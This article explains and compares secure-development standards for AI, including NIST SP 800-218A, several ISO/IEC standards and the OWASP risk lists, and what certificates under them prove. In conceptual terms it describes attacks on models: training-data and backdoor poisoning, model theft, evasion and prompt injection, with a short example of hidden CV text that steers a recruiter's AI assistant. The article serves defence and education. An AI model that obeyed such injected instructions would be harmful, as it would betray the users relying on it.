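# Secure-development standards for AI beyond NIST: ISO/IEC, OWASP, ETSI and their legal status

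## What does NIST SP 800-218A cover, and why would anyone need another standard?

Secure-development standards for artificial intelligence (AI) set out how to build security into a model and the software around it, from design to release. The main American one is Special Publication 800-218A, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, issued in July 2024. Other bodies have written their own. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission publish joint standards under the label ISO/IEC. OWASP, a non-profit community of software-security specialists, publishes lists of common weaknesses and ways to check for them. ETSI, a European standards organisation, has a security baseline for AI. All of these are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

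Most of these standards distinguish between a model, which is the trained component, and an AI system, which is the product or service built around one or more models, including its data, software and interfaces. A hospital that buys a triage chatbot buys an AI system, and the model inside it may come from a company the hospital has never dealt with.

### What machine learning gives an attacker to aim at

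A reviewer can check what a conventional program does by reading the code its programmers wrote. A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from training, in which an algorithm adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model weights, until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. A reviewer can't simply read the weights to find out what the model will do. An attacker can therefore target the training data, the weights or the inputs (for a language model, prompts in plain language), none of which has a close equivalent in ordinary software.

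Someone who can change the training examples can change a model's behaviour without touching any code. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's catalogue of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines data poisoning as an attack in which the adversary inserts or modifies part of the training data. For example, if a mail filter keeps learning from its users, a spammer might send it messages that teach it to let advertising through. The first poisoning attacks the catalogue describes date from 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and from 2008, against spam filters. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker adds a pattern, such as a small yellow square, to some of the training pictures, and later adds the same pattern to any picture they want the model to get wrong.

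Training data can also leak. In membership inference, an attacker works out from a model's answers whether a particular record was in the training set. If the model was trained only on patients of a cancer clinic, confirming that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. In model inversion, the attacker reconstructs the data itself, for instance by querying a face-recognition model until a recognisable portrait of an enrolled person emerges. The closest entry to model inversion in the catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues is data reconstruction, which they describe as inferring the content or features of training data.

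The weights are the valuable part of a model, and anyone who has the file containing them can run the model or alter it. Model poisoning means tampering with a model, or with a pre-trained component, before anyone uses it. For example, an attacker might upload a doctored copy of a popular open model to a public repository and wait for companies to build on it. According to Vassilev and colleagues, poisoning is most prevalent in supply chains of this kind and in federated learning, where many participants train one model together by sending updates to a central server. Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour or parameters, often without a break-in. For example, a rival could put a few hundred thousand sentences through a paid translation service and train its own model on the results.

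Inputs are the easiest target to reach, because a deployed system has to accept them from strangers. Evasion means crafting an input that makes a trained model give a wrong output. In the standard example, a few marks on a stop sign make a car's vision model classify it as a speed-limit sign. Prompt injection places instructions in a model's input to change its behaviour. A user can type the instructions directly, or they can be in a document or web page that the model reads, which is called indirect prompt injection. For example, a job applicant might hide white text in a CV telling the recruiter's AI assistant to rank it first. Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024), who wrote SP 800-218A under the title *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, attribute part of the difficulty to the blurred boundary between a system's code and its data. A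 language model receives both its instructions and the material it has to process in the same stream of text.

Defences against these attacks are weaker than security engineers are used to. Modern cryptography often rests on formal proofs, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable proofs. People adopt most mitigations because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them. Any standard can therefore recommend that developers check training data for poisoning, but it cannot name a check that rules poisoning out.

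NIST is revising the catalogue. On 9 November 2026 it released a draft of the next edition (NIST, 2026), open for comment until 18 December, which concentrates on AI agents, meaning systems that act through tools such as a web browser or a command line. The draft uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the 2025 edition used "AI", and the agency's general topic page on the subject is now also titled *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017).

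### The framework underneath

SP 800-218A is an add-on, and NIST warns against using it alone. The document it supplements is SP 800-218, the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), which applies to software of every kind. NIST drew the framework's practices from existing guides by OWASP and by two industry groups, BSA and SAFECode. Its project page, NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF*, arranges them in four groups:

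- **Prepare the Organization (PO)** deals with people, processes and technology: who is responsible, what the security requirements are, which tools developers use.
- **Protect the Software (PS)** deals with guarding every component against tampering and unauthorised access.
- **Produce Well-Secured Software (PW)** deals with design, coding, review and testing.
- **Respond to Vulnerabilities (RV)** deals with the flaws that remain after release, and with stopping the same kind from recurring.

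Each practice breaks down into tasks. PW.7, for example, is the practice of reviewing human-readable code for vulnerabilities. PW.7.1 is to decide whether people, automated tools or both should do the review, and PW.7.2 is to carry it out and record the findings. The framework describes outcomes and leaves the method to the organisation. It also gives optional examples of how to do a task and references to older guides.

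A community profile adapts this general framework to a particular use. It keeps the framework's practices and tasks as a baseline and adds recommendations, notes, references and sometimes new tasks. SP 800-218A is the community profile for AI model development. Booth and colleagues wrote it for companies that develop models, companies that build products on those models, and organisations that buy the products. They expect these parties to share the tasks, and a buyer can sign an agreement that states which party performs each task and how each will attest that it has done so.

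### What the profile adds for AI

The profile contains 48 tasks. Six are new, and 42 come from version 1.1 of the SSDF, a few with altered wording. Ten of those 42 have no AI-specific additions, so developers refer to the SSDF for them.

Every task has the same layout. PW.3.1, one of the new ones, shows all the parts that matter:

| Part of the entry | Content for PW.3.1 |
|---|---|
| Practice | PW.3: confirm the integrity of data before training, testing, fine-tuning or aligning a model with it |
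| Task | Analyse the data for signs of poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering, and mitigate the risks as necessary |
| Priority | High |
| Recommendation R1 | Verify the data's integrity and, when known, its provenance |
| Recommendation R2 | Choose and apply suitable methods of analysing and altering the data, such as anomaly detection, filtering or noise reduction |
| Consideration C1 | Consider having a person examine the data |
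| References | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (Measure 2.1; Manage 1.2 and 1.3); OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (LLM03, LLM06) |

R marks something the organisation should do, C marks something it should consider doing, and N, which doesn't appear here, marks a note with further information. A combined code such as "PW.3.1.R2" identifies a single recommendation, which is useful in a contract. "High" priority means critically important compared with the other tasks, and an organisation may set its own order. The OWASP codes refer to version 1.1 of the OWASP list, from 2023, in which LLM03 is training data poisoning and LLM06 is the disclosure of sensitive information.

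The other two tasks under PW.3 carry medium priority. PW.3.2 is to track where all the data came from and to document which data have no known origin. SP 800-218A acknowledges that verification is sometimes impossible because the origin is unknown. The list of unknowns could be long for a model trained on text gathered from across the web. PW.3.3 is to include adversarial samples, which are inputs made to fool the model, in the training and testing data to help the model resist them. SP 800-218A also recommends putting controls around those samples, since they are hazardous themselves.

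Two more new tasks, both high priority, concern storage. PS.1.2 extends protection against unauthorised access and modification to training, testing, fine-tuning and aligning data. PS.1.3 does the same for model weights and configuration parameters. It recommends keeping the weights apart from the training data, continuously monitoring their integrity (and their confidentiality, if the model is closed), and restricting access to those who need it. Further measures should match the risk, such as encryption, digital signatures, authorisation by more than one person, and air-gapped environments (computers with no network connection). Some of the profile's strictest wording is in its additions to an older task, PS.1.1. Access to weights should be indirect only, and developers should consider preventing all human access to them. Reward models, which score a model's outputs during training, should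 also be stored separately from the models and data.

The sixth new task, PO.5.3, is to monitor the development environment continuously for suspicious activity and raise alerts when activity around a model passes a risk threshold. Monitoring only the finished product would miss the theft of model weights before release.

The additions to existing tasks are more uneven. Some are substantial, but others do little more than remind readers that AI counts as software, such as the one saying that leadership should commit to secure development "involving AI models". Among the substantial ones, PW.1.1 says the developer's threat modelling should cover poisoned training data, theft of weights and adversarial prompts that cause a denial of service. It should also consider whether significant security decisions depend on the model with no human in the loop. Under PW.4.4, the developer should verify,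 scan and test models from outside suppliers before use, along with any reward models and datasets that come with them. Under PS.2.1, a supplier should provide cryptographic hashes or digital signatures for a model so that the recipient can detect tampering. PS.3.2 recommends tracking which models were trained on sensitive data, such as health records, and deciding whether to limit access to those models to people already cleared for the data. PW.8.2 calls for retesting whenever developers retrain a model or add a data source. Because rebuilding a large model is slow and expensive, RV.2.2 covers criteria for rolling back to an earlier version, and suggests being ready to stop using a model at any time.

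Some of the priorities look odd. Some common model file formats can run code when opened, so a downloaded model may carry malware. Yet PW.6.1, the task that covers safer formats, has low priority, and its advice on them is only something to consider. Scanning every model for malware and backdoors, under PW.7.2, has high priority, but Booth and colleagues give no method for it and write in their introduction that some models are too complex to inspect easily and thoroughly. The profile covers what to do, and in 2024 NIST was still considering whether to add examples of how to do it.

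### What the profile leaves out

SP 800-218A covers model development, from finding data through training and evaluation to integrating a model into other software. Its largest gap is the deployment and operation of AI systems, which it deliberately excludes. RV.1.1 does recommend logging, monitoring and analysing all of a model's inputs and outputs, which seems clearly meant for a running service. But a company that operates a chatbot will find no systematic guidance on how to configure it, who should have access to it, or what it may do with the tools it can reach.

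Data governance is mostly absent too. SP 800-218A covers the security of data that developers use to build a model, but not the rest of the data's life cycle. The documents that a finished assistant looks up while answering a question are not development data, so they fall outside this scope, even though indirect prompt injection commonly arrives through them. The tasks never use the term "prompt injection", but they address it through advice on validating inputs and outputs (PW.5.1) and references to LLM01, the OWASP list's entry for it.

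The profile is also limited to certain kinds of model. It addresses generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, and dual-use foundation models. The latter are narrowly defined as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses, that perform or could easily be made to perform very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public safety, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A bank's fraud detector fits neither category, yet in March 2025 Vassilev and colleagues wrote that predictive systems like it still made up most industrial applications of AI. The bank can use PW.3, which suits a classifier well, but NIST did not choose the profile's priorities for this case, and the profile covers evasion, probably the attack the bank has most reason to fear, only briefly beyond PW.3.3.

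SP 800-218A also excludes risks other than cybersecurity, and refers readers to other NIST publications for privacy, intellectual property and bias. It does not distinguish between human-written and AI-generated code, on the assumption that developers will evaluate all code before using it.

Booth and colleagues call SP 800-218A a starting point, not a checklist, and say organisations should adapt or omit items according to their own assessment of risk. This is sensible advice for an engineering team, but it means that two suppliers can both truthfully say they follow the document after doing quite different things. A customer who wants comparable evidence from different suppliers, or a certificate from an independent auditor, needs something else, and so does a company that has to satisfy a European regulator.

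### Where the profile stands now

NIST wrote the profile because of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.1(a) required NIST to write a companion to the SSDF for generative AI and dual-use foundation models. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, six months after NIST published the profile.

The profile survived the revocation. NIST had issued it under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, a statute the revocation did not affect, and the 13 April 2026 version of NIST's project page still lists it as final. Its glossary still takes its definitions of an AI model, an AI system and a dual-use foundation model from the revoked order. The profile is voluntary for companies outside government, as it was before the revocation. Federal suppliers had to attest to practices from the parent framework under a rule the government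 has since withdrawn.

The parent framework is under revision. Executive Order 14306 of June 2025 directed NIST to update it, and a draft, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), was published on 17 December 2025, with comments due by 30 January 2026. In a slide presentation on the draft, NIST described two new practices. PO.6 is a plan for continuous improvement of the development process. PS.4 concerns robust and reliable updates, preferably ones that customers can control. PS.4 could matter a good deal to anyone whose product depends on a hosted model that its supplier can replace overnight, but it is general software advice. SP 800-218A supplements version 1.1 and has no AI-specific items for PS.4.

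NIST planned to publish the final version by 31 March 2026. Two weeks later, its project page still listed version 1.1, from February 2022, as final. A contract that cites "the SSDF" should therefore name the version.

### Kinds of document, and the words "shall" and "should"

People call nearly all of these publications "standards", though they do different jobs. A requirements standard contains statements that an assessor can check, and an organisation can claim conformity with it. ISO/IEC 27001, on managing information security, is the best-known example. Some requirements standards also support certification, in which an independent body formally states that an organisation or product meets them. A guidance standard explains and recommends, and there is nothing in it to certify against. ISO/IEC 27002, which describes security controls in detail, is of this type, and SP 800-218A works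 in the same way although no international committee wrote it. (A control is any technical or organisational measure that reduces a security risk.)

An awareness list, such as the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, is shorter and less ambitious. It names the most important weaknesses so that developers know what to worry about. A team can use it to start a discussion of threats, but complying with it has no settled meaning. A verification checklist, such as OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard, consists of statements that a tester can confirm or reject for a given application. The statements are sorted into levels of rigour, and a customer can require a particular level in a contract without relying on a certification scheme.

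The quickest way to identify the type of document is to look at its verbs. ISO and IEC drafting rules use "shall" for requirements, "should" for recommendations, "may" for permission and "can" for possibility. ETSI follows much the same convention. To claim conformity, an organisation must meet every "shall" that applies to it, but it can skip a "should", though a careful assessor will want to know why. A single document often contains both, so a supplier that claims to meet a standard may have followed none of its recommendations.

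Neither word makes a standard legally binding. The "shall" in a voluntary standard binds only those who claim conformity or have promised it in a contract. In a statute or an executive order, the same word binds whoever the text addresses. For example, Executive Order 14306 instructs NIST on what the SSDF update "shall include", but that instruction places no obligation on the companies that read the update.

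## What do the ISO/IEC standards ask for?

Five ISO/IEC standards cover the security of AI systems. ISO/IEC 27090, published in October 2026, deals with attacks on AI. The other four cover how an organisation manages information security, how it manages AI, how engineers build and run AI systems, and how they protect personal data in those systems. A company can't be certified against ISO/IEC 27090, only against two of the other four.

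| Standard | Subject | What kind of document | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Attacks specific to AI systems | Guidance | First edition, October 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 27091 | Privacy in AI systems | Guidance | Final draft, July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Managing information security | Requirements, with certification | Third edition, October 2022 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Managing AI | Requirements, with certification | First edition, December 2023 |
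| ISO/IEC 5338 | Life cycle of an AI system | Description of processes | First edition, December 2023 |

### How ISO and IEC make and sell a standard

The members of ISO and IEC are national bodies, such as BSI in Britain and DIN in Germany. The two organisations work together on information technology in a committee called JTC 1. Its subcommittee for security and privacy, SC 27, wrote 27001 and 27090, and its subcommittee for AI, SC 42, wrote 42001 and 5338. Experts from the member countries draft the text, and a national committee in each country sends in comments and decides how to vote. Britain's committee for 27090 is IST/33/4, according to BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026).

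A draft goes through several rounds of comments and votes. The project record for 27090 begins on 15 September 2022 (ISO/IEC, 2025). Voting on the committee draft closed on 21 March 2024 (ISO/IEC, 2024), and voting on the next version, the draft international standard, closed on 10 July 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). The final draft was registered on 12 March 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026). Members can only accept or reject a final draft, in a vote that takes about eight weeks. For 42001, that vote ran from 6 October to 1 December 2023 (ISO/IEC, 2023). Only editorial corrections are possible by this stage, so the technical content of 27090 was about seven months old when the standard was published.

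The national bodies then sell the text, often under their own labels and at very different prices. Ireland's NSAI (2026) charges €82 for 42001, while Sweden's SIS charges €276.44 for a printed copy of the same standard (*SS-EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026*, 2026). One shop lists the 19-page 27001 at $197 (ISO/IEC, 2022). NIST, OWASP and ETSI provide their documents for free.

A customer who wants to check what a supplier means by "in line with ISO/IEC 27090" has to buy the standard, so many engineers will only ever see a summary. The free material consists of the official scope, ISO's abstract and outlines of the contents. These show what the standard covers and how it is structured, but not the exact wording of its advice.

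### ISO/IEC 27090: attacks on AI systems

ISO/IEC (2026) published 27090 on 14 October. According to its official scope, the standard covers only "security threats and compromises specific to artificial intelligence (AI) systems", over the whole life cycle, and is for organisations of any type or size that develop or use such systems. It is wider than SP 800-218A because it covers every kind of AI, including a bank's fraud detector, and also applies to organisations that only use AI, such as a hospital running a chatbot it did not build.

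ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090* is the fullest open description of the standard. It is a page on the consultancy IsecT's website about this family of standards. The standard has three main clauses.

Clause 5 covers applying information security to AI. According to ISO's abstract, established cybersecurity practices remain essential. An AI system runs on ordinary servers, so a thief with an administrator's password can copy the model weights without knowing any machine learning.

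Clause 6, the core of the document, describes at least a dozen types of compromise, including data and model poisoning, evasion, membership inference, model inversion, model theft, prompt injection and output injection. In output injection, the model's answer carries an attack on the software that receives it. For example, a chatbot's answer might contain a script that runs in the user's browser when the answer appears on the page.

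Each threat gets about a page, which covers the attack, its possible consequences for the organisation, and ways to detect and mitigate it, in that order. For a rival who copies a translation service, the description would explain how the rival trains a model on the service's answers. The consequences would include the lost investment and the rival's ability to practise evasion attacks on the copy without anyone noticing. Detection would mean looking for customers with odd patterns of queries, and mitigation might mean limiting how many queries they can send. An engineer can learn from a page what to worry about and, from the standard's long list of references, where to read more, but would need more detail to build a defence.

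Clause 7 covers mitigations and how they interact with threats and with each other. Lists of controls usually leave out these interactions, which matter a good deal in machine learning. Training a model on adversarial samples, as SP 800-218A recommends, makes it harder to evade but can also make it easier to work out which records were in the training set, so a hospital might reasonably decide against it. Hiding a model's confidence scores makes the model harder to copy, but it also hides the scores from the doctor who reads its output.

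Annex A, the first of three, maps attacks to stages of the life cycle and to the assets they threaten. Rob van der Veer, who worked on 27090, showed a table of this kind in a talk at the International Telecommunication Union (van der Veer (2024), in *(Gen)AI security & privacy controls*). The table lists model theft three times, because an attacker can harvest the model's answers through normal use, break into the system where the model runs, or take the parameters from the developers' own environment. Limiting queries helps only against the first, so a company that says it has dealt with model theft may have addressed only one of the three. Annex B covers AI-specific versions of conventional attacks, and Annex C covers federated learning.

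OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a free online guide, helped to shape the ISO/IEC text, and CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard *prEN 18282* (2026) borrows the text's definition of data poisoning. In the draft's version, the definition also covers data that a system looks up while it is running. SP 800-218A excludes such data.

Everything in ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance. Its stated purpose is to "provide information to organizations to help them better understand" the threats, so an auditor cannot pass or fail a company against it. There is no 27090 certificate, and a supplier who advertises one is mistaken or dishonest. A supplier's claim to "follow" 27090 could mean that a team worked through every threat and recorded its decisions, or only that someone bought a copy. A customer who wants binding commitments from a supplier should write the specific measures into the contract.

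### ISO/IEC 27001: managing information security

An organisation can also make the advice in 27090 checkable by bringing it into its information security management system. Such a system is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines the organisation uses to find and deal with risks to its information. ISO/IEC 27001 sets out the requirements. The organisation has to decide what the system covers, assess the risks, choose controls, audit itself, report to its management and correct what goes wrong.

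An annex to ISO/IEC 27001 lists 93 controls, which the organisation compares with its own. It then draws up a statement of applicability, which records the controls it has chosen and its reasons for leaving out the rest. Several of the 93 matter to developers, such as those on secure coding, administrators' access rights and security across the development life cycle. None of the 93 is specific to AI. For instance, one restricts access to source code, but the organisation has to work out for itself that its model weights deserve at least the same protection.

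The list is only a minimum for comparison, and an organisation may take controls from anywhere. For example, a company could choose a measure against model extraction from ISO/IEC 27090 and enter it in its statement of applicability. The advice in 27090 is still voluntary, but the company has now committed itself to that measure, and the auditor can ask to see it working.

Independent certification bodies, not ISO, do the audits and issue the certificates, and a national accreditation body checks that they are competent. The sales page of SIST (2026), the Slovenian standards institute, advertises BSI, Bureau Veritas and DNV, which are accredited in Britain, France and Norway respectively. The auditors first review an organisation's documents, then visit to see whether the organisation follows them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year until it expires.

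Every certificate has a scope, which is worth reading because a certificate that covered only the supplier's head office would look much the same on a website as one that covered the product. *Finseo Achieves ISO 27001 Certification to Bring Enterprise-Ready Security* (IT Business Net, 2026) reports that the 27001 certificate the software company Finseo announced in November 2026 covers "the development, operation and support of the Finseo platform", which is a useful scope for a customer of the platform.

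### ISO/IEC 42001: managing AI

ISO/IEC 42001 is the AI counterpart of 27001, the information security standard. Its official scope, as listed by the Estonian standards body EVS (2026), covers the requirements for establishing, running and improving an AI management system in organisations that provide or use products with AI in them. Its clauses follow the same order as those of 27001, and it is designed to be combined with 27001 and with ISO 9001, the quality management standard (ISO/IEC, 2025). A company that has already implemented either one can reuse much of its existing management system.

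ISO/IEC 42001 covers much more than security. The contents list in Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) shows an annex of eleven possible objectives for an organisation that uses AI, including security, safety, privacy, robustness and transparency. A company with a good 42001 programme may therefore spend most of its effort on fairness or on explaining decisions to customers.

The standard has its own list of controls, 38 of them in nine groups by the count of RiskProfs, a site for risk managers. The largest group, with nine controls, concerns the life cycle of AI systems. These are the ones with the most bearing on security:

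| Control | What the organisation does | Why it matters for security |
|---|---|---|
| A.4.3 to A.4.5 | Documents its data, tools and computing resources | Gives it an inventory of what an attacker could go for |
| A.6.2.4 | Defines how it verifies and validates an AI system | Can include attacks by testers, if the organisation decides so |
| A.6.2.6 | Monitors the system in operation | The accompanying guidance names data poisoning, model stealing and model inversion |
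| A.6.2.8 | Keeps event logs | Lets investigators reconstruct an attack |
| A.7.5 | Records where data came from | Helps to trace poisoned data |
| A.8.4 | Plans how to tell users about incidents | Gives users a chance to protect themselves |
| A.10.3 | Makes sure suppliers fit its approach to AI | Covers pre-trained models from elsewhere |

These controls call for a process but let the organisation decide how rigorous it is. A.6.2.4 does not specify which attacks to test or how many the model must withstand. AI Era's *ISO/IEC 42001*, an anonymous reference page, describes the standard as having no technical security controls and leaving those to 27001. This goes slightly too far, since event logging counts as a technical control, but it is right about measures against model theft. SP 800-218A calls for encrypting the weights and keeping them apart from the training data, but no control in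 42001 calls for either.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate proves about a model

Companies now publicly announce these certificates. In October 2026, *Vocalbeats.AI wins ISO/IEC 42001 certification for AI governance* (The Datatech Times, 2026) reported that the German testing company TÜV SÜD had certified a Singapore developer of AI apps to ISO/IEC 42001 and renewed its certificates for ISO/IEC 27001 and for ISO/IEC 27701, on privacy management. What should a customer conclude from them about the security of the models in such apps?

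If the supplier of a hospital's triage chatbot holds a 42001 certificate that covers the product, an outside auditor has found that the supplier has an AI policy and people responsible for it, assesses the risks of its systems and their impact on patients, and keeps the required records. The auditor has also found that the supplier has a procedure for working out why something went wrong and changing the system. The certificate therefore gives the hospital evidence that a supplier's own claim to follow SP 800-218A does not.

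But the certificate covers the organisation, and the auditor has probably never attacked the chatbot. Auditors sample records and interview staff. If the supplier's own plan called for prompt injection tests, they can check that the tests were done, but they have no pass mark for the results. The supplier might also have identified prompt injection as a risk, judged it tolerable, and recorded who accepted it and why. That can satisfy the standard without making the chatbot any harder to hijack.

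The certificate is also weak evidence about any particular version of the model. If the supplier retrains the chatbot a week after the audit, the certificate remains valid because the management system is still in place. If the chatbot runs on another company's language model, the audit covers only the supplier's dealings with that company, not how that company protects its training data.

Two suppliers with identical certificates can differ greatly in how well their models resist attack. A hospital concerned about such attacks should ask for the certificate's exact scope, the statement of applicability (which ISO/IEC 42001 requires, as 27001 does) and the results of recent security tests on the version it will use. A 27001 certificate is more useful than a 42001 certificate for judging whether someone could steal the model's weights from a server, provided the 27001 scope includes where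 the weights are stored.

### ISO/IEC 5338 and ISO/IEC 27091

ISO/IEC 5338 exists because AI teams had skipped practices that other software teams learned long ago. Van der Veer, its lead author, described a typical AI system as built by data scientists in the lab, with no test code, no documentation and little security. His evidence came from a benchmark by his employer, the Software Improvement Group, which is paid to review other companies' software, but the complaint was common.

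ISO/IEC 5338 adapts 12207, the existing standard for the software life cycle. Most of its processes are familiar, from working out what users need to disposing of the system, but some are new. Knowledge acquisition covers gathering the knowledge about its field that the system needs, and AI data engineering covers collecting, labelling and preparing data and tracking its origin. Continuous validation means checking a model after release as well, because its accuracy can decline as real-world conditions come to differ from its training data.

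Little of ISO/IEC 5338 is about attackers, but several parts affect security. Van der Veer points out that AI engineers work with real data. Programmers of ordinary software can often develop with invented records and keep the real ones in the production system. A team that trains a model on patient files keeps those files in the development environment, which is often less well guarded than production. The standard's retirement stage includes considering data destruction. ISO/IEC 27090 also draws on 5338 for its account of the life cycle.

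ISO/IEC 27091 will be the privacy companion to 27090. ISO/IEC (2026) registered the final draft on 13 July 2026, and the standard was still unpublished in mid-October. It too will be guidance, for organisations of every size that develop or use AI. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27091* describes the previous draft as having three main parts: a framework for analysing privacy risks, a discussion of privacy attacks on models, and advice on privacy at each stage of the life cycle. The suggested measures are fairly generic and include limiting access, removing or replacing names in the data, and filtering the model's inputs and outputs.

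Both 27090 and 27091 cover membership inference and model inversion. The overlap makes sense because an attack that reveals whose records a cancer clinic used to train a model is a security incident for the clinic and also discloses the patients' diagnoses. The draft of 27091 starts from the harm to the people in the data and refers to 27090 for security in general.

### Is 27090 too late, and too narrow?

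Work on 27090 began in September 2022, in the same week that the programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection and about eleven weeks before ChatGPT appeared. The standard took four years. *AI security standard 27090*, an ISO27001security blog post from shortly before the standard's publication, complains about the "ISO sausage machine" and asks why the text stayed so narrow when at least some later developments were predictable.

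The same post defends ISO on the grounds that an international standard takes three years or more to prepare and agree, while the risks in this field change daily, and that ISO improves its standards from one edition to the next. The drafters also seem to have kept up to some extent. ISO27001security's outline of the 2025 draft, also titled *ISO/IEC 27090*, does not mention prompt injection among its examples of threats, but its outline of the published text does. Both outlines give only examples, so this difference may reflect the website's choices more than the committee's.

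The delay makes 27090 a poor source for current defences, but it is still a reasonable overview of the subject. The categories of attack change slowly. Researchers were poisoning spam filters in 2008, and what an engineer learns about poisoning from 27090 will remain valid. Advice on detection and mitigation goes out of date much faster, because new attacks regularly defeat defences that used to work. Judging by their titles, no clause or annex is devoted to AI agents, the focus of NIST's November 2026 draft catalogue of attacks. ISO has to review a standard only every five years, so 27090 could remain unchanged until 2031 unless it is revised early.

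The other complaint is about whom the standard guards against. ISO27001security finds it mostly concerned with deliberate attacks by capable outsiders. Design flaws, bugs and power failures get little attention, and neither do the organisation's own staff. The wording of the scope moved in this direction during drafting. In 2024 it covered "security threats and failures" in AI systems, and the published version has "threats and compromises" instead. ("Failures" was a vague word, and the website had asked what it meant, so the change may have been meant only as a clarification.)

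The best reply is that other standards in the family already deal with accidents and insiders. The 93 controls in 27001 include background checks on staff, separation of duties, backups and protection against power cuts. A power cut is the same problem for an AI system as for a payroll system, so 27090 would gain little by repeating the advice. Harm to people outside the organisation, which is also missing from 27090 according to the website, is covered by the impact assessments in 42001. The draft of 27091 also discusses insider risk.

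This works well for power cuts but less well for insiders. An engineer with permission to change the training data can plant a backdoor that no background check will find, and a colleague can do similar damage by accidentally loading the wrong dataset. These problems are specific to AI, and 27001 has no AI-specific content. Technical measures against poisoning will catch some of them, since a corrupted record looks the same whoever put it there, but measures that rely on keeping strangers out won't. A company that uses 27090 should therefore review its list of threats again and ask what an employee could do, on purpose or by mistake, in each case.

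ISO27001security's February 2026 post *AI security standard at FDIS* argues that technical controls are only part of managing AI risk, and that deciding whether to use AI at all matters at least as much. Neither 27090 nor 27091 helps much with that decision. An organisation with a 42001 management system can at least raise the question in its impact assessment before the AI system goes live.

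## What do the OWASP documents cover, and can they serve as standards?

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is best known for its list of the ten most serious security risks in web applications, which first appeared in 2003. Its volunteers have since written several documents on AI, all free. The most famous, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, only ranks risks, but the AI Security Verification Standard consists of requirements that a tester can check.

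### How OWASP projects work

An OWASP project starts when someone volunteers to lead it and finds others willing to help. The plan for an early AI project, the Top 5 Machine Learning Risks, was typical. OWASP asked volunteers to tell the leaders how much time they had, and promised a new edition every year. Each edition would start as a draft on GitHub, then go through community comments and a check at a security conference before the final list was published. Unlike in ISO or IEC, national bodies have no vote at any stage.

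Each OWASP project has a status, from Incubator for new projects to Flagship for the most established. The status does not mean that anyone outside OWASP has checked the text. Two teams can also work on the same subject. For example, OWASP has an AI Security Verification Standard and also a Large Language Model Security Verification Standard, an Incubator project with much the same purpose.

OWASP's GenAI Security Project does most of the organization's work on language models and agents. The project claims more than 30,000 members in a September press release, OWASP (2026), but that figure counts LinkedIn followers. Far fewer people write the documents. The latest list of language-model risks had "hundreds" of expert contributors, according to the same release, and the AI Exchange, a free online guide, has 83 named contributors, according to OWASP's page for volunteers.

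### The Machine Learning Security Top 10

This list covers machine learning of every kind, so it suits the bank's fraud detector that SP 800-218A leaves out.

| Code | Entry | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| ML01 | Input manipulation attack | Crafts an input that the model gets wrong (evasion) |
| ML02 | Data poisoning attack | Tampers with the training data |
| ML03 | Model inversion attack | Reconstructs training data from the model's answers |
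| ML04 | Membership inference attack | Works out whether a record was in the training data |
| ML05 | Model theft | Copies the model or steals its parameters |
| ML06 | AI supply chain attacks | Compromises a library, dataset or model that others use |
| ML07 | Transfer learning attack | Plants bad behaviour in a model that others will adapt |
| ML08 | Model skewing | Feeds false feedback to a model that keeps learning |
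| ML09 | Output integrity attack | Changes the model's answer on its way to the user |
| ML10 | Model poisoning | Alters the model's parameters directly |

Each entry is short, with a description, ways to prevent the attack, a rough risk score and one or two examples. For ML01, Security Boulevard's *Reviewing the OWASP Machine Learning Top 10 Risks* (2023) gives the case of an intrusion detection system that uses machine learning to spot attacks on a network. If the model raises an alarm when a connection scores above a threshold, an intruder can vary details that don't affect the attack, such as its timing or packet size, until the score falls below that threshold. The entry's advice is to train the model on adversarial samples, choose model designs that resist them, and validate inputs. Validation helps least in this case because every packet the intruder sends is valid.

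ML08 concerns models that learn from their own results. In its example, a lender uses a model to predict which applicants will repay, and regularly retrains it on feedback about past loans. An attacker who wants a loan sends the system false records showing that risky applicants like him repaid theirs. After the next retraining, the model approves him. He needs access only to the feedback channel, not to the original training data. The lender should control who can send feedback, check that it is genuine, and investigate sudden changes in the model's decisions.

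False loan records are also poisoned training data, so the same attack fits ML02. This overlap doesn't matter when a team uses the list to start a discussion, but it would matter to a tester who had to report a result for each entry.

The list is still an Incubator project, in draft at version 0.3. OWASP's project page says the draft "is being modified frequently", but all ten entries are labelled 2023, and the project's wiki, OWASP (2023), was last edited on 24 August 2023. The last substantive changes also seem to date from that year, when ML01, formerly "adversarial attack", got its present name. AI Era's page *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* calls the project dormant, which looks right. The attacks are still real, but a fraud team that wants current advice on them should go to the AI Exchange.

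### The Top 10 for LLM Applications, 2026 edition

OWASP has put much more effort into large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. The third edition of its LLM list came out on 3 August 2026 according to its download page (OWASP, 2026), or on 4 August according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

| 2026 | Entry | 2025 | What goes wrong |
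|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Instructions in the input change the model's behaviour |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | The system reveals personal data, trade secrets or passwords |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The model has more tools, permissions or independence than its job needs |
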